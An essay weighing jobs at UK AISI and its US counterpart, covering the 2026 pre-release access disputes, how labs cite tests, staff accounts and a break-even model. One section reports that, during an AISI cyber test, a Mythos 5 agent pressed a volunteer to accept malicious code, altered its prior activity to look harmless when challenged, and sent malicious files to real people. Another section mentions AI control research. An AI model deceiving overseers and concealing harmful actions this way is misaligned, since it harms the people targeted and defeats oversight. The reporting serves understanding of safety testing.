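Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no lab had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no reason. It had offered the model only to some American organisations, so people in Britain couldn't officially use it either. But Fable 5.1, which came out the same day on the same underlying model, was generally available, and the reports do not establish whether UK AISI had tested it.

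The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said UK AISI was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic, to make models safer". The spokesperson added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to speak well of it publicly, even right after the company has refused a test.

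On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. A senior US official also said the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, American agencies must have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI began.

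The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to share new models again, though neither they nor the president's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

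Mythos 5.1 is the only model clearly reported to have launched without British testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the 22 September launches as another refusal by Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this to him. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna therefore probably went untested by Britain before release. Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from British testers is also unclear. Butcher attributes the decision to the White House request, which is possible only if officials made the request at least three weeks before Politico reported it.

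None of these launches appears to have waited for UK AISI. Its access depended first on a company's choice and then on an American office's request, and it regained access because a minister lobbied for it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that a tester that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy group, thought any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about the loss of testing, because he considers UK AISI more capable overall than its American counterpart.

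McBride may be too pessimistic, because the White House gave way quickly. But someone who joins UK AISI to test unreleased models can expect access to be interrupted again, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

### How labs cite the tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a "system card", the document in which a lab describes a new model's tests. The card had separate sections for CAISI's biology and cyber tests and for UK AISI's tests of hacking ability and safeguards, placed among results from private testers, which is an ordinary way to report tests. Readers could also compare OpenAI's account of the safeguards with UK AISI's statement that it hadn't verified the final version.

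In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and METR to show that it has arranged external evaluations, but the entry does not include their findings. OpenAI was more open about the commercial benefit in 2025, when it listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of working with the institutes.

Anthropic relied on government testing most heavily when the US government restricted Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and that the tests had shown them to be "substantially more effective" than those of any earlier model. Anthropic didn't say how many of those hours were the institutes' or whether either institute agreed with the comparison.

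When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", referring to the old and new safeguards. It cited no CAISI report and named no official. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, then presented Anthropic's phrase "extraordinarily strong" as a quotation from CAISI, though it attributed the claim to Anthropic. This is the clearest example of a government test giving a product more authority than the public evidence supports.

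In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, and it did not claim that Fable 5 was safe. It also asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all leading developers. Anthropic used the test to defend a product while asking for binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that labs cite voluntary testing mainly to avoid regulation. Other labs may behave differently.

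Alarming test results have also come out around the time of a launch without stopping it. According to the news site Forkast, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations, writing malicious code and inventing identities to get it into shared software. OpenAI gave the institute the model before launch and still released it.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody can know how a launch would have gone without the institute's testing. Labs also use their own staff and private testers, who might have found the same flaws a week later. Mythos 5.1 launched without British testing, but it is a weak comparison because American organisations had access to it and Anthropic restricted who could use it. A fairer comparison would need a list of every flaw each tester found, with the dates it was found and fixed, which no lab has published.

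The published repairs are probably an unrepresentative sample, because labs choose what to disclose. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. This is reasonable, because describing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. But the same secrecy would hide a warning that a lab ignored or a release that a lab quietly postponed because of a test.

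Even less is now made public about American testing. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting). A CAISI evaluation might still lead to a fix or a warning to another agency, but outsiders would learn of it only from the lab or a leak.

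The rules of American testing are also secret. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for government records. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary framework completed in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what a lab is supposed to do under the framework when testers find a serious flaw, or whether anyone must respond to CAISI's findings before the model goes on sale.

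## What staff report, and what it means for taking a job

People who have worked at the institutes may know things that outsiders can't check, such as whether a lab ever ignored a serious warning. The fullest public accounts are by Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, who joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and left in 2026.

### Irving's two accounts

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving gave two reasons for leaving DeepMind. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks in time to act. He also expected to achieve much more at the institute than on a lab's safety team, because senior technical people willing to work close to policy were especially scarce. He asked many people for advice, and all but one preferred the institute.

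The move also relieved Irving's worry that safety work at a lab speeds up AI development as well as making AI safer. He thought the benefits often outweighed the harm, but he found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day".

In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called the institute his favourite job so far. He was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He describes several kinds of influence from his two years:

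- He and his colleagues advised senior decision makers, and he saw technical research inform "key policy choices".
- In his first few days, officials asked him to check the wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024.
- British officials and other governments took up the institute's results on Claude Mythos.
- The institute did independent research. Irving had once assumed that most safety research belonged in labs, and now calls that "a bad take". He thinks labs pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink, and outsiders can try others.

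None of these gives the institute leverage over a release. The Mythos results come closest to constraining a lab, because officials could act on them, but Irving reports only that people took an interest. His research example is also ambiguous. It concerns AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its operators. When the institute began studying this, no developer had such defences, so staff simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed control monitors, but Irving doesn't credit the institute with this.

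He says much of the influence happens out of public view: "I assure you it is happening". He was in a position to know, but he was recruiting in both texts. The first ends with an invitation to apply, and in the second he asks experienced research directors to take over his old job. He also planned to stay on as an adviser. If he knew of a release the institute had stopped, he had a strong reason to mention it, unless it was confidential.

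Irving is taking his own research to a nonprofit. Candidates who want to do independent research can do so without a government job.

### What other staff say

In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said that after the team reports a problem, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His account matches the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, though he didn't say how often a fix works.

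Many of Davies' colleagues turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for jobs that pay at most £145,000, except for senior leaders. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and when the article appeared in May 2026, it could soon be worth $900 billion. These sacrifices are good evidence that staff believe in the work, but not that the work achieves much.

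Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, was more doubtful about the tests themselves. In the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight said of evaluations that "they're getting more reliable, but they're not very reliable". One problem is that test answers leak into training data, so a model can pass a known test and fail a slightly different one. Knight also said that testing a general model can't guarantee its later safety, which depends on who uses it and for what. For these reasons, Knight favoured encouraging safety tests but opposed a law requiring a particular score.

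By then Knight had moved to Scale AI, which sells testing and works with both institutes. That gives Knight a commercial interest in testing for specific uses, but little reason to exaggerate the weakness of tests in general.

Knight also recalled that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, used to make the case for the American institute by saying that "safety breeds trust, trust spurs adoption, and adoption leads to innovation". Public trust in AI was therefore one of the institute's aims, rather than something labs extracted from the testing afterwards. Such trust is good if the tests justify it, but Knight doubted that they could guarantee safety.

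Former testers rarely offer harsh criticism in public, but that is weak evidence that they're satisfied. Knight said pre-release testing usually involves confidentiality agreements. Two former officials described CAISSI's recent troubles anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. People who hope to work in industry also have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

### Two different job offers

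CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, the government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public reason for his resignation. By November the head of NIST was also CAISSI's acting director.

The reporting line has become unclear too. The two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.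 A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices whose talks with OpenAI led to the request to limit GPT-5.6's launch, so a tester who reports to them may be closer to release decisions than anyone at UK AISI. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would probably not notice if an official suppressed a finding.

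UK AISI is more stable. In August it replaced its interim director with Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who helped to set it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute also has far more money than CAISSI and still publishes research. UKTN describes its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as "now scrapped", but the institute's careers page still lists it as part of that department, so a candidate should ask which minister the institute now answers to.

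On that careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute offers recruits access to several models before release and "direct influence on how frontier AI is governed and deployed globally". It can't guarantee either. Labs can refuse access, as the interruption this autumn showed, and the institute has no power over deployment. It had no technical vacancies in November. When it hires technical staff, it takes almost all nationalities and sponsors visas. Some posts, though, need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level.

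The job may also change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research on verification. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect. Working on Inspect is an underrated reason to take a job at the British institute, because an engineer who improves it makes other people's tests better without a lab's permission.

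### A direct risk of the work

Testing can itself harm people. In the cyber evaluation that UK AISI reported in August 2026, staff deliberately gave AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Some prompts were misconfigured, and the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the runs live, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. General network monitoring eventually picked up unusual traffic.

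The Mythos 5 agent that was pressing a volunteer to accept malicious code edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone challenged it. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to describing the agents as "going rogue", because people had equipped them to hack. Her objection implies that the people who design such a test share responsibility for what the agents do. UK AISI has since studied why the model behaved this way in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), so other testers can learn from the accident. The chance of another accident is still a drawback of joining a cyber team.

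### The alternatives

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, recommends both institutes. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists them among the top alternatives to a job at a lab, but notes that they struggle to recruit because they pay less. The nonprofit last revised the article substantially in August 2024, so the advice doesn't account for CAISI losing two directors.

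A lab's safety team usually has better access to models, more computing power and closer contact with the people who decide on a release. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, but it advises against most other lab jobs because they mainly speed up AI. It also warns about "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so high that people stay after deciding they should leave. Having friends outside the company and enough savings to quit can make it easier to leave.

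*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a more pessimistic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to substantially improve a lab's chances of making very powerful AI safe. It adds that a binding agreement might stop the researcher from taking a useful discovery elsewhere. The first objection also applies to an institute, where one more tester may change little.

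Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research may now see more than government testers do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups. These let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Someone who mainly wants to look closely at a lab may therefore do better at METR. But these evaluators also need the labs' consent, which was Alfour's main complaint, and they lack an institute's direct route to ministers and security agencies.

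Of these options, only campaigning for a binding law aims at the power that all the testers lack. A law could give every later finding more effect, but most campaigns fail, and when one succeeds it is nearly impossible to tell how much any one campaigner contributed. British civil servants must stay politically impartial, so someone who joins UK AISI largely gives up public campaigning while they work there. They could campaign after leaving, and their testing experience would give them more authority.

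### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new hire adds 4 findings a year, each worth 1 unit of good if somebody acts on it. The hire also gives labs a little more cover, which does 0.5 units of harm, and their best other job would do 1.5 units of good. If *p* is the share of findings that somebody acts on, joining is better when

4*p* − 0.5 > 1.5

so joining breaks even when *p* is 50%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a lot:

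| Assumption | Calculation | Share of findings that must lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| As above | (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 4 | 50% |
| The cover comes from the institute's existence, not from one more hire | 1.5 ÷ 4 | 37.5% |
| The labs would have found half of the flaws anyway | (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 | 100% |
| The hire also does research worth 1 unit, whatever the labs do | (0.5 + 1.5 − 1) ÷ 4 | 25% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first for a junior post. A lab can say that UK AISI tested its model whether the institute has 100 staff or 101. A famous researcher might give labs more cover, because their reputation would make the institute more credible.

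Duplicated findings matter more than cover in this example. If the labs would have found half of the flaws anyway, the hire breaks even only if somebody acts on every remaining one. The runner-up for the post would have found some of those flaws too, which reduces the difference the hire makes. 80,000 Hours thinks a person's choice still matters, because a job offer is some evidence that they would do the work better than the next candidate. The hire makes a larger difference if the post would otherwise stay empty, which is more likely for posts that need the senior researchers Irving described as scarce.

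The example treats all findings as equally valuable, but one that stops a serious attack could be worth more than a career of small repairs. The example also leaves out the expected harm from accidents, which should be counted alongside the harm from providing cover.

### What to ask at interview

A candidate can learn some of these inputs from the institute. A manager should know roughly how many findings a person in the post produces, how many led to a fix and how many the lab already knew about. Nobody at the institute can say how much harm the cover does, and the candidate has to judge the value of their other options themselves. UK AISI's hiring process includes a conversation with leadership, which is a good time to ask:

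- Of the problems your team reported in the past year, what share led to a fix or a government decision? Did you test the fixes yourselves?
- How many had the lab or another tester already found?
- How long did you have with each of the last three models, and did you get versions without safeguards?
- Has a lab ever released a model despite a serious warning from you? Who in government heard about it, and what did they do?
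- Who can change, delay or block a report? At CAISSI, who would be my manager, and is that in writing?
- What would I work on if a lab cut off access for two months?
- Who watches the agents during a risky test, and can that person stop it?
- Would you fill this post if I turned it down?
- What could I say publicly after leaving, and how soon could I work for a lab?

Managers may have to keep lab names and the details of flaws confidential, but they should still be able to estimate what share of findings led to action. If they won't, the candidate should ask someone who has left the team, and assume the share is low if no estimate is available.
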